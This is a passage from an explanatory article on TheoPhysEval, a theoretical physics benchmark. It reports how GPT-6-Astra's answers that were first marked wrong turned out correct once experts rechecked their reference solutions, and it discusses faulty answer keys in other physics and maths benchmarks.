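# GPT-6-Astra answers that physicists first marked wrong and then found correct

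## The 50 problems and how their reference answers were made

TheoPhysEval tests how well AI systems solve research problems in theoretical physics. It has 50 problems, none with a published answer. Its 35 authors, most of them academic physicists, released it in October 2026. They first marked several of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra as wrong. The experts behind those problems then rechecked their own solutions and found errors, and each corrected solution matched the model's answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the final score as 49 out of 50. Tabarrok (2026), in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, singled out the reversal as the most remarkable part of the story.

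Each problem had a reference solution, which is the problem author's own worked calculation, and a reference answer, which is the final value from that calculation. The model's answers were compared with these, so a correct answer gets marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong.

### What the organisers asked for

The test grew out of an informal trial described in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). Around May 2026, Suvrat Raju, a theorist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published. The model's answer was wrong but closer than he expected, and he decided to repeat the experiment on a larger scale.

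Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind coordinated the project and recruited the experts. Four moderators (A. Ramesh Chandra, Aaghaz Mahajan, Ainesh Sanyal and Mianqi Wang) refined the problems, wrote the code and ran the evaluation. The problems came from 32 contributors, including Raju and two of the moderators. The organisers mostly invited people they knew, which they admit shaped the mix of topics.

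Each problem had to relate to current research and have a known solution that was simple to verify, difficult to guess, and impossible to look up in the literature or anywhere else. The organisers also asked contributors to hold off publishing their solutions for a while, so that the answers would not leak into the material that AI systems are trained on or search.

It is hard to meet all of these requirements at once. Physicists want to publish important new results, and the organisers told contributors to do so, which left real but minor work for the test. Kagan-Kans quotes Raju as saying that contributors either gave up a possible publication or did a small research project specially for the test.

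Chandra and colleagues call the results "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist uses a known technique to extend an existing result to a case nobody has worked out. The answer is technically new and occasionally publishable, but not groundbreaking. Supervisors often set such problems for graduate students who are starting research. Chandra and colleagues estimate, without having timed a panel of physicists, that a world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI help, and that experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer.

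Contributors to TheoPhysEval were asked for the hardest problems they could come up with, but no problem was thrown out because an AI system could solve it. This matters here because a test-maker who keeps only the problems that current models fail will also collect some with wrong reference answers, since a correct solution to such a problem looks like a failure. TheoPhysEval at least did not have this particular bias.

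### Old notes and altered calculations

Some contributors took a problem from their research notes that they had worked through but never bothered to publish. More often, they started from one of their own recent papers and changed a setting in the calculation, such as the number of dimensions or the value of a parameter. The new answer can be impossible to guess from the old one. The contributor gets it by modifying existing code or algebra, while anyone else has to find the paper, reconstruct the method and adapt it.

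One of the problems shows how this goes. It asks for the Page time of a black string, which is a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension. The Page time is roughly the moment when the entropy of the black hole's radiation stops growing. The prompt is two sentences long. It gives the angle of the two surfaces, called branes, that bound the space, it fixes the temperature, and it explains none of its terms. A solver would be expected to proceed like this:

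1. Find a 2021 paper, by Raju and several co-authors, that treats a similar problem in five-dimensional spacetime.
2. Rework its equations for four dimensions.
3. Solve the new equations numerically. They have no closed-form solution and they misbehave at the end points, so the solver expands them in a series near those points and then uses a "shooting" routine, which guesses the missing starting values, integrates across and adjusts the guess until the condition at the far end holds.
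4. Compare the two kinds of surface named in the prompt and read off the time.

Raju took about a day to do this, building on his own earlier calculation. Chandra and colleagues think that before modern AI agents, only a few other experts could have done it, and that it would have taken them several days.

The shortcut saves time and, up to a point, improves accuracy. The original code has already produced a published result, which is one serious check on it, but the altered part is unchecked. In this problem, every formula that depends on the number of dimensions has to change, and it is easy to miss one. Two of the weaker AI systems in the test made this mistake. They took formulas from the 2021 paper that hold in five dimensions and applied them in four.

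### Why few people had checked the answers

When a physicist publishes a calculation, other people can find mistakes in it. Co-authors read it, a referee may work through parts of it, and researchers who later need the result will often redo a piece of it and complain if theirs doesn't match. Many errors survive these checks, but an unpublished answer has usually had none of them. One person worked it out, perhaps with a collaborator, and had little reason to polish something that was never going to a journal.

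The organisers could not easily get round this, because the rule that kept the answers away from AI systems also kept them away from other physicists. They also could not do the checking themselves, because the problems cover eleven themes, from quantum field theory (seven problems) and gravitation and cosmology (six) to stochastic processes and biological physics (five). One asks about the instabilities of a chain of fermions, another for a numerical simulation of fluid flowing over a flat plate. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set, and think that a single expert would often struggle to cover even one theme. They describe no round in which a second specialist reworked each solution before the AI systems ran. At their estimate of about a day per problem, such a round would have taken something like fifty working days in total, from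 fifty suitable people or from fewer people with unusually wide expertise.

Other test-makers have arranged for more review. A worldwide panel of researchers designed and verified the 50 original problems in *CMT-Benchmark*, which covers condensed matter theory. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, more than 50 physicists created the 71 research challenges in a test called CritPt, and experts reviewed them. Review is easier to organise within one field, such as condensed matter theory, than across eleven themes.

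Errors were easier to catch in some of the 50 reference answers than in others. The four problems on electronic structure form a chain that begins with the energies of single boron and magnesium atoms. The US standards institute NIST has tabulated those energies to high precision, and the prompt requires agreement with the tables to within one ten-thousandth of a hartree, the standard atomic unit of energy. Anyone who runs the calculation can therefore check the first step against the tables, although the grade depends on other values, such as the electron density at the nucleus. For a problem about how much energy passes through an interface between two quantum systems, a separate group published a solution after the evaluation had ended. The contributor's care was the main protection against errors in answers that had no table or later paper to compare them with.

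### Contributors' use of AI

Some contributors used AI tools to help solve their own problems. Chandra and colleagues disclose this and concede that their set does not meet the stricter standard of being "untouched by AI". They do not say which problems or tools were involved.

Their stated worry is leakage. A contributor who types an unpublished problem into a commercial chatbot gives it to the company that runs the chatbot, and it could in principle end up in the training data of a later model. Also, if an AI tool did part of the algebra behind a reference answer, a later model's agreement with that answer is weaker evidence than agreement with a physicist who worked by hand, since related models may tend to make the same mistakes. On the disputed problems, though, the model at first disagreed with the reference answer, so it was plainly not reproducing a leaked copy.

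The moderators also used several AI agents, including Astra, to write evaluation code and analyse the results.

### Turning formulas into numbers

The organisers supplied values for the physical quantities and asked for a number. Calculations in theoretical physics often end with a formula, but formulas are hard to mark automatically. The same formula can be written in many equivalent ways, and two solvers may use different letters for the same quantity. The organisers considered having a language model translate each answer into standard notation and test whether it equals the reference solution, but decided against it because the model could make mistakes.

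They illustrate the change with a problem about axions, hypothetical light particles that could convert into photons. The original question asked for the rate at which axions turn into photons by scattering off the electrons in a solid. It set no external electric field, put the material at zero temperature, and wanted both fast and slow axions considered. The natural answer is a formula containing the material's dielectric function $\varepsilon$, which describes how the charges in the material respond to an electric field. To get a number out of it, the organisers added a specific material. They described it by its loss function, the imaginary part of $-1/\varepsilon$, which measures how readily a material absorbs a given energy and momentum. For their material this function is a single, infinitely sharp spike (a delta function) at the energy $\omega_p$, with a total weight of $\pi\omega_p/2$,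 so the material absorbs at that one energy only. The rest of the addition fixed the inputs:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Axion-photon coupling | $10^{-10}\ \mathrm{GeV}^{-1}$ |
| Absorption energy $\omega_p$ | 16.6 eV |
| Refractive index | 1.5 |
| Axion speed | $10^{-3}$ of the speed of light |
| Axion mass, case 1 | 25 eV |
| Axion mass, case 2 | 15 eV |

An agent had to report the slow-axion rate for both masses, in electronvolts. The masses are well chosen because they lie on either side of 16.6 eV. A slow axion of 15 eV does not carry enough energy to excite this material, so the second rate should be zero. An agent that had the general formula slightly wrong might still give a plausible rate for the first mass but get the second wrong.

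The human-derived formulas also had to be converted to numbers, which added a step where errors could enter. Even if a contributor's formula is correct, the reference answer will be wrong if someone substitutes the numbers incorrectly. In the axion problem, the coupling is in inverse GeV while the other energies are in eV. The rate depends on the square of the coupling, so forgetting to convert would change the result by a factor of $10^{18}$. Someone would notice an error that large, but a missing factor of two would be much harder to spot from the number alone. With a formula, a physicist can at least check whether it behaves sensibly when the axion gets heavier or the coupling goes to zero.

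One exception is a problem that shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that generates it. More than one equation can fit, so any that matched the curve well by eye would be accepted.

### The agents and the two tracks

Chandra and colleagues tested five agents. They use "agent" to mean a language model with software that lets it run code, read files and, where the rules allow, search the web. GPT-6-Astra ran in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. From here on, "Astra" and "Opus" mean these two pairings. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran in Antigravity. The other two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, have openly downloadable weights and ran in Codex and Claude Code respectively. These are ordinary products, not systems built for physics. Each agent got the prompt and worked without hints.

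Every agent attempted the problems on two tracks. On the realistic track, it could search the web and use local tools. On the isolated track, it had only the local tools, so it had to recall any formulas the prompt left out. Astra's score of 49 out of 50 is from the realistic track.

Each task had only two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory. The organisers set no cost limit, but they stopped most tasks after eight hours and allowed twenty for the linked electronic-structure problems. To save time and money, they ran the full set only once per agent on each track. Language models can answer the same question differently between runs, so a repeat might change any score by a problem or two.

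## Wrong reference answers found in earlier tests of AI

Tests released before TheoPhysEval also had wrong reference answers. A month before it came out, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) re-graded six widely used physics tests in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. The team, mostly at Yale University, had noticed that physicists who used the latest models in their own work found them strong, yet the same models failed half or more of the questions on some leading tests.

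Three of the six tests (UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics) consist largely of exercises and exam-style problems at undergraduate level or above. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: CMT-Benchmark, CritPt, and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a general test of 2,500 hard academic questions.

### Who was to blame for 250 rejected answers

Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model older than Astra, on 502 questions from HLE and the three exercise-based tests. The marking software rejected its answers to 250 of them. Physics PhD students compared each rejected answer with the question and the reference answer. They attributed 143 rejections (57%) to the question or the reference answer, 95 (38%) to the marking software and 12 (5%) to the model.

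Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. Most of the disagreements were about whether the question or the software was at fault. At least one student blamed the model in only 22 of them, and even if the third review had blamed it in all 22, its share of the blame would have stayed below 15%. Both students also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which is a bigger concern than their disagreements because it could have pushed them towards the same verdict.

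The procedure for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt was stricter in that a specialist checked every selected question, whether or not a model had failed it, and was asked to sketch an approach before reading any reference solution. However, only one specialist reviewed each question. These specialists repaired faulty questions where they could, while the team removed faulty questions from the other four tests.

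The scores below are for GPT-5.6-Sol in September 2026, averaged over repeated attempts.

| Test | Questions reviewed | Faulty question or reference answer | Score before | Score after | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | 98 of 202 | 86 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 of 50 | 30 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 49 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 54 |
| PHYBench | 56 of 100 | 13 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 87 |
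| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 26 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 74 |
| UGPhysics | 22 of 100 | 18 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 82 |

### What the faults looked like

Some reference answers were plainly wrong. One HLE question concerns four distant stars. To one observer, the angle between every pair of stars is the same. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at $3\pi/4$ to both. The question asks for $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$ as the second observer would measure it. Relativity changes the individual angles but leaves this combination the same for everyone:

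$$\frac{(1-\cos\theta_{14})(1-\cos\theta_{23})}{(1-\cos\theta_{34})(1-\cos\theta_{12})}$$

It equals 1 for the first observer, so it equals 1 for the second too. The answer is therefore $(1-\cos\theta_{12})/(1-\cos\theta_{23}) = 1/(1+\sqrt{2}/2) = 2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59, and the model got this right. The reference answer was $-\sqrt{2}$. The reviewer found that the question's author had the correct algebraic expression but made an arithmetic error in the last line. The error should have been easy to catch, because $1-\cos\theta$ is never negative, so a ratio of two such terms can't be negative.

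Other questions had no single right answer. A PRISM-Physics item asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and lists three possible times, but gives no distance or speed. The model replied that nobody could determine the answer, and the software marked this reply wrong. A CritPt problem asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic model without specifying whether its formula uses Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Physicists use both conventions, and the two energies differ by a factor of four.

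The marking software also made mistakes. On a PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. These are equal, but the software compared how they were written and gave the model zero.

The model's real mistakes were often not the kind a physicist would expect. On one HLE question about particle diagrams, it correctly found the three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. It then added their reciprocals when it should have added the factors themselves.

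### How much the higher scores prove

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE rose because the review removed 86 of the 202 questions. On average, the model answered about 96 of 202 correctly before the review and about 91 of 116 afterwards. If the reviewers wrongly judged some of the removed questions faulty, the corrected score is too high. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved them correctly, but they don't give a count.

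New reviewers found something wrong with 30 of the 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark, even though its makers had verified them. Between the two rounds of marking, the average number of correct answers rose from about 31 to about 43. This evidence is better because nearly all the problems stayed in and the same software marked both rounds.

Ansari and colleagues put wrong reference answers in the same category as badly posed questions, so none of these counts covers wrong answers alone. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a separate count. The team, based mainly at Durham University, took the text-only HLE physics questions, set aside multiple-choice and simple recall items, and closely examined the remaining 99. They judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical and reported them to HLE's organisers.

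That 16% is far below the 43% of HLE physics questions that Ansari and colleagues removed, partly because the two teams counted different things. Yeadon and colleagues dealt separately with questions that allow several answers. One of these, on metal fatigue, requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes $10^7$, but $10^6$ is an equally standard choice.

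### CritPt

CritPt was reviewed more carefully than most tests of AI. According to Epoch AI, its challenges received an average of more than 40 hours of expert review each. Ansari and colleagues still found defects in 21 of the 56 challenges they examined.

The specialists could not check CritPt's official reference answers, which are private, so they solved the problems themselves and marked the models against their own solutions. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges with the wording unchanged, compared with its published score of 32.3% on all 70, so better wording can't explain the gap.

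Wrong official answers may not explain the whole gap, because the two runs also differed in other ways. The published score came from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which ran the problems without any agent software, according to its *CritPt Benchmark*. Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol inside Codex, with tools. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is a fairer comparison because it had no tools in their runs, and its score still rose from 17.7% on the original 70 challenges to 54.6% on the 54 corrected ones. Tools are therefore not the full explanation, though the figures don't separate the effect of wrong official answers from that of faulty marking software.

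Anthropic also had experts correct CritPt. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that the model scored 88.4%, averaged over 16 attempts, after corrections to 31 problem statements. Ansari and colleagues cite this result.

The uncorrected test made Astra look weak at physics. In mid-September, Sous (2026), one of the Yale authors, noted in the blog post *Is Physics Dead?* that Astra did no better on it than GPT-5.6-Sol, which scored 32%. In early December 2026, the highest score on the uncorrected test was still only 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

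The CritPt team has since released a revised dataset of 70 problems, CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a "hard subset" of 40, which leaves out 30 problems that seven leading models each solved in all five attempts when v2 came out. Each of those models must therefore have scored at least 43% on the full revised set, higher than any model's score on the original. Here too, some of the improvement may come from tools, since v2 lets models run code.

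### When the final answer matches

A reference answer can also make bad reasoning look good. To measure how often solutions with correct final answers contain mistakes, Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 step-by-step solutions from three AI models to 79 HLE physics questions. They corrected the reference answers in which they had found errors. Physicists checked 174 of the solutions, and two AI models debated all of them. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which verdict.

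Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of those contained a false step. In eight, the mistake was in a side branch or the model repaired it before the end. In seven, it concerned an extra claim that the answer didn't need, and in another seven it was a slip in the numbers or algebra that didn't change the requested result. Only the other two rested on an argument that failed. In one of them, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model's answer, "down", was correct by luck, because it argued that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity.

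When a hard question has a specific answer, matching the reference answer is good evidence that the solver did the physics properly, though some steps may still be wrong. A match is poor evidence if the reference answer is wrong, because the model and the question's author may have made the same mistake. The Yale review would have missed such matches in HLE and the exercise-based tests, because the students looked only at rejected answers.

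Yeadon and colleagues also tested how a wrong reference answer affects an AI checking someone else's work. They gave seven AI checkers a flawed solution and told them that its incorrect final answer was known to be correct. The checkers reported an error 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. When the researchers paired a sound solution with a false reference answer, reports of errors rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the checker named a specific step in the middle of the sound derivation as the mistake. An AI checker that trusts the reference answer is therefore unreliable for testing whether that answer is right.

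### Chemistry, biology and mathematics

These problems also occur outside physics. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for science, published a review of HLE's chemistry and biology questions and concluded that about 30% of the answers were likely wrong. HLE's makers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that they cleaned and refined with help from researchers in the relevant fields.

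Mathematics tests can contain errors too, even though a proof can settle whether an answer is correct. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that an audit found small but critical errors in 42% of the original problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June 2026 with 338 problems, 12 fewer than before. All the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed much the same. Claude Fable 5 led the hardest tier that month with 88%.

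The stable ranking is expected, because every model that solves a problem loses the same point when the reference answer is wrong. These errors therefore have little effect on comparisons between models, but a much larger effect on estimates of how close the best model is to a perfect score.

### Better agents and the share of faulty answers

Suppose a test has 100 problems and 5 of the reference answers are wrong, a lower rate than any of these reviews suggests. An early agent makes real mistakes on 40 problems and a later one on 2. For simplicity, assume that both agents correctly solve the 5 problems with wrong reference answers.

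| | Early agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes | 40 | 2 |
| Correct answers marked wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Total marked wrong | 45 | 7 |
| Share due to a faulty reference answer | 11% | 71% |
| Score before correction | 55% | 93% |
| Score after correction | 60% | 98% |

In general, if $f$ reference answers are faulty and the agent makes $e$ real mistakes, the share is $f/(f+e)$. Because $f$ stays fixed, the share approaches 100% as $e$ shrinks. Spreading the agent's mistakes evenly over all 100 problems changes the shares only slightly, to about 7% and 71%.

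A physicist who assumes that a mismatch is the agent's mistake will be right about nine times in ten with the early agent, but wrong more often than not with the later one. A test-maker who never rechecks the reference answers would also conclude that the later agent had stalled at 93%, and might look for a weakness in the agent's physics to explain the missing points.

The calculation gives only the odds before anyone looks at a particular problem. To find out which of the seven rejected answers are right, someone has to redo the physics, as the contributors to TheoPhysEval did when they found their own errors.

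## The first marking and what a mismatch can mean

A computer program marked the answers to TheoPhysEval inside Harbor, a framework for testing AI agents. At the end of each task, the agent submitted a number or a list of numbers, and the program compared them with the reference answer. An answer that was close enough scored 1, and any other answer scored 0, regardless of the working.

### How close an answer had to be

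The required accuracy varied a great deal. The prompts that Chandra and colleagues print include these limits:

| Quantity | Permitted difference |
|---|---|
| Results of the three lattice problems | about 1% |
| Energies in a magnesium diboride crystal (most of them) | $5\times10^{-4}$ hartree |
| Positions of two orbiting charges | $10^{-4}$ per coordinate |
| Electric potentials inside boron and magnesium atoms | $10^{-5}$ hartree |
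| Integrals in a two-loop particle calculation | $5\times10^{-11}$ |
| Number of energy bands that cross a given level | none |

In the lattice problems, particles sit on a grid of points. Physicists usually estimate quantities in these problems by random sampling, which leaves some statistical noise, so an error limit much tighter than 1% would exclude good answers.

When the error limit is tight, two competent physicists can get answers that don't match. The boron and magnesium problem needs an approximate formula for how electrons avoid one another, and several respectable formulas exist. The prompt specifies the VWN formula rather than Perdew-Zunger because the two differ by more than the required accuracy. It also specifies that "density" means $n(r)$ and not $4\pi r^2 n(r)$, which physicists also often plot but which is zero at the nucleus ($r=0$) for every atom.

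An agent could also score 0 without giving a wrong number. On the realistic track, Opus repeatedly hit its output limit on a quantum field theory problem and submitted nothing valid. It solved the same problem on the isolated track.

### Four explanations for one wrong number

In the earlier tests, Ansari and colleagues often traced a rejected answer to the marking software. The software has an easier job in TheoPhysEval, since it compares only numbers. That leaves four main explanations for a mismatch:

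- The agent made a mistake.
- The reference solution contains a mistake.
- The prompt is ambiguous and has more than one correct answer.
- The agent and the contributor used different conventions, meaning choices of sign, unit or normalisation that change the number but not the physics.

The number alone often can't settle which it is. One of the easier problems makes a good example. It concerns particles that scatter off each other in seven-dimensional spacetime. A function $R(z)$ describes part of the process at each scattering angle, with $z=-1$ for particles that bounce straight back. It is a sum of four standard polynomials:

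$$R(z)=c_0C_0(z)+c_1C_1(z)+c_2C_2(z)+c_3C_3(z)$$

The prompt gives $c_0=7$, $c_1=-2$ and $c_2=5$, and the physics requires that $R(-1)=0$. In seven dimensions the polynomials equal 1, −4, 10 and −20 at $z=-1$, so

$$7+8+50-20c_3=0, \qquad c_3=3.25$$

The agent has to report $108c_3+67\alpha$, where $\alpha=26/27$ comes from a similar condition. The result is about 415.52, and all five agents passed this problem on both tracks.

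Suppose instead that an agent had reported 1576.52. This is the result for $c_3=14$, which follows if the polynomials equal 1, −1, 1 and −1 at $z=-1$, as they do in four dimensions. The agent may have used the wrong dimension. But the contributor could have made the same mistake, in which case the reference answer would be 1576.52 and the program would reject 415.52. If the prompt had left out the number of dimensions, both answers would be defensible. A solver could also get $c_3=14$ in seven dimensions by rescaling the polynomials so that each equals 1 at $z=1$, which is a matter of convention. The real prompt states the dimension and the scaling, so only 415.52 is right.

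Many mismatches in TheoPhysEval were ordinary mistakes by the agents. GLM made a sign error early in the linked electronic-structure problems on the realistic track and failed all four, although it passed all four on the isolated track. In a problem about particles swirling around two vortices, Opus took its starting conditions from a published paper, although the prompt specified different ones. The required answer to that problem combines three areas into one number, $(B_1+10^5B_2+10^6B_3)/d^2$, so after a mismatch someone has to read the agent's working to find out which area is wrong.

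### A series for π with a number missing

Chandra and colleagues identify two prompts that did not fully specify what the agent should calculate. One starts from a series for π:

$$\pi = 4 - \sum_{n\ge 1} \frac{(b_n)_{n-1}}{n!}\left(\frac{2}{n+\tfrac12} - \frac{1}{n+\lambda}\right), \qquad b_n = \frac{(n+\tfrac12)^2}{n+\lambda} - n$$

The symbol $(b_n)_{n-1}$ means a product of $n-1$ factors, starting with $b_n$ and each 1 larger than the last. The solver may choose $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, the series turns into the familiar $4-\frac{4}{3}+\frac{4}{5}-\dots$, which converges very slowly. The series converges much faster at $\lambda=21/2$, the value in the prompt, where adding the terms from $n=1$ to $n=10$ brings the total to within about $5\times10^{-7}$ of π.

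The agent must then derive a second series for π from a formula that physicists developed for string theory. The formula contains a whole number $N$, which sets how many terms the solver subtracts to improve convergence. The agent must report whether the new series converges faster (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the errors of the old and new series after ten terms.

The prompt doesn't give a value for $N$. An agent that takes $N=1$ derives a different series from one that takes $N=2$, so the two can report different errors without either having made a mistake. The prompt is ambiguous because $N$ changes the calculation, not just how the result is written.

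"First 10 terms" is also slightly ambiguous. If a solver counts the leading 4 as a term and stops at $n=9$, the error of the old series is about $8\times10^{-6}$, roughly sixteen times larger.

Opus failed this problem on both tracks for a different reason. Chandra and colleagues report that it made a real mistake, drawing the wrong conclusion about how fast a series converges.

### Wormholes measured on different scales

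The other prompt concerns Euclidean wormholes. These are solutions of the equations of gravity in which a throat connects two regions, with time treated mathematically like another direction in space. The agent must report three numbers: a length, the critical value of that length for the wormhole to be free of singularities, and the ratio of a quantity called the action to the wormhole's axion charge.

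The lengths are distances in moduli space, an abstract space in which each point stands for one set of values of the fields. To measure them, a physicist needs a metric, which is a rule for turning small changes in the fields into distances, and the prompt doesn't fix the metric's overall scale. If one physicist's metric is twice another's, all of her lengths are $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. Both the length and the critical length grow by this factor, so the two physicists get different numbers but agree about whether the wormhole is regular. Similarly, a definition that makes the charge twice as large halves the ratio.

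These are differences of convention. The prompt also omits the values that the fields approach far from the wormhole. This looks more like missing information, because those values are part of the solution's description.

### How the organisers widened the marking

The organisers found both gaps through an automated analysis of the answers after the final runs. They then widened the marking key to allow for the choices the agents had made. For π, the key now accepts answers based on $N=1$ or $N=2$. If a future agent makes another choice, Chandra and colleagues advise checking its answer by hand.

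Even with the wider key, only Astra passed both problems, and it did so on both tracks. Opus passed only the wormhole problem, and the other three agents failed both.

Writing a marking key after seeing the answers is somewhat risky. The key is fair if a physicist works out the correct value for each permitted choice and compares it with the agent's number, but unfair if the organisers accepted the number just because the choice behind it seemed reasonable. Chandra and colleagues say that the key allows for the observed choices, but they don't describe how they calculated the additional values.

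Widening a key is different from correcting a reference solution. In the π problem, the contributor's answer can be correct for one value of $N$, and the widened key adds a second correct answer. When a reference solution contains an error, correcting it means removing the old answer, and an agent that matched that answer should lose its mark. The errors that contributors found when rechecking their own work require this kind of correction.

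Chandra and colleagues warn that there may be other ambiguities they didn't detect. One printed prompt, about the space close to a black hole's horizon, says that two labels $k$ and $\tilde{k}$ can only be −1, 0 or 1. It then asks for the radii $L$ and $R$ when $k=3$ and $\tilde{k}=2$. The equations are

$$V-\frac{2\tilde{k}}{R^2}+\frac{V_{\mathrm{BH}}}{R^4}=0, \qquad \frac{2k}{L^2}=V-\frac{V_{\mathrm{BH}}}{R^4}$$

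with $V=3/4$ and $V_{\mathrm{BH}}=1$. A solver who just puts in the numbers gets $L\approx2.905$ and $R\approx2.252$. One who insists on the allowed labels would use $k=\tilde{k}=1$ and get $L=2$ and $R=\sqrt{2}$, or might refuse to answer. Astra passed this problem on both tracks. On the isolated track, though, it wrongly rejected two other problems as impossible to solve, so a prompt that appears to contradict itself could plausibly cost an agent a mark.

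### What Astra scored at first

According to Kagan-Kans, Raju reported at a colloquium in September, before the full set was ready, that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. In a post that Tabarrok quotes, Raju puts Astra's initial score on the finished set "in the late eighties", with Opus close behind. Kagan-Kans gives Astra's score as nearly 90%.

Neither account gives an exact count, but few counts fit. With 50 problems, each one is worth 2 percentage points:

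| Correct answers at first | Score | Marks gained on the way to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 86% | 6 |
| 44 | 88% | 5 |
| 45 | 90% | 4 |

A score of 88% fits both descriptions best. "Late eighties" could loosely mean 86%, but 90% is too high for either description. So five or six of Astra's marks changed from wrong to right. Chandra and colleagues say only that they first marked Astra wrong on "several additional problems" besides the one it still fails, which asks for an equation to fit a curve.

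The estimate assumes that the 50 problems, Astra's answers and the other marking rules stayed the same between the two scores. If the organisers ran Astra again in between, a mark or two could have changed by chance.

The widened key is the most obvious reason the assumption about marking rules might be wrong. If the first marking counted Astra wrong on both the π and wormhole problems, two of the five or six changes came from widening the key. Corrected reference solutions would then account for only three or four, which could still fairly be called "several".

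If Opus was behind Astra at first, it must have gained marks too, because it started with at most 43 correct answers and finished with 46. On the same assumptions, at least three of the marking changes helped both agents.

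## The recheck and what is public about the affected problems

The organisers found the contributors' errors while trying to learn why the agents had failed, not through a planned audit of the reference answers.

### How a mark changed

Raju gives the fuller account of the recheck, in the post that Tabarrok quotes. It went roughly like this:

1. The marking program rejected an agent's answer, and the organisers started looking for the agent's mistake.
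2. The model maintained that its own answer was right and the contributor's was wrong.
3. The organisers went back to the contributor.
4. The contributor found an error in the reference solution and revised the reference answer.
5. The revised answer agreed with Astra's, so Astra's mark changed from 0 to 1.

Raju writes that Astra's score "started to inch up" as the revisions came in. Probably five or six of its marks changed.

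For the last step, the organisers could enter the new reference answer and mark the stored answers again without rerunning any agent, because the program only compares numbers. It isn't clear that they did this. Chandra and colleagues mention "final runs" on standardised virtual machines, which suggests earlier trial runs. If the organisers corrected a solution between a trial and the final run, Astra had to reach the right answer a second time, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

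The recheck was also quick, taking about three weeks at most if it began only after both scores were in. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Raju's initial scores include it, and Tabarrok quoted the post on 15 October. Three weeks is enough to redo a handful of calculations that each take an expert about a day. It leaves less time for outside specialists to review the corrections, and Chandra and colleagues don't mention any such review.

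If one of the corrected problems came from Raju or a moderator, the same small team investigated the mismatch, found the error and approved the new answer.

### Two accounts from one team

In the paper, Chandra and colleagues describe the whole episode in three sentences. They first judged that Astra had made errors in several additional problems. After "closer examination and consultation with the experts", they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's solution was right "in all these cases".

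Raju is one of the paper's authors, so his post is not independent confirmation. He says that before the organisers went back to the experts, the models, "especially Astra", insisted that they were right. The paper doesn't mention any model disputing a reference answer, so someone who read only the paper might assume that the organisers had become suspicious on their own.

The accounts also differ slightly on how often the experts were wrong. Chandra and colleagues write "all these cases", while Raju says that the experts found errors "in multiple instances", which allows for instances in which they found none. The two accounts can both be true, because Raju's phrase covers other models as well as Astra. Astra finished with one failure on the realistic track, so every other mismatch there must have been resolved in its favour. The other models finished with between 4 and 29 failures each,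 and some of their answers may have differed from reference answers that were correct.

In both accounts, the errors were in the experts' calculations. Raju describes them as "buried deep", an unlikely description of a typing mistake in the answer key or a slip in turning a finished formula into a number. "Subtle" is harder to interpret, because the organisers were describing their colleagues' mistakes, and possibly their own, and they give no example.

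Later retellings go further, including two carried by Huxiu (虎嗅网), a Chinese business and technology site. In one, *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), the writer credits Astra with picking out hidden errors in several human solutions. Raju says only that the models disputed the answers and that the experts then found the errors. Astra may have pointed to the faulty steps, but this isn't in either first-hand account, and it is much easier to say that an answer is wrong than to find the error in the calculation.

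虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) adds that the researchers showed Astra the human answers and that it still said the humans were wrong. This detail isn't in the first-hand accounts either, but it would matter if true, because a false reference answer often misled AI checkers in Yeadon and colleagues' experiment. If Astra kept its answer after seeing a conflicting official one, it resisted that kind of pressure. If it never saw the official answer, "insisted" may mean little more than that it rechecked its work and got the same number.

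Astra's answer gave the contributors a reason to look again, and the mark changed because a contributor found an error and recalculated. Tabarrok's conclusion that "the AI answers were ground truth for testing the experts" overstates what happened, because the ground truth in a test is the answer that decides the mark, and Astra's answer never had that role.

### Which reference answers were wrong

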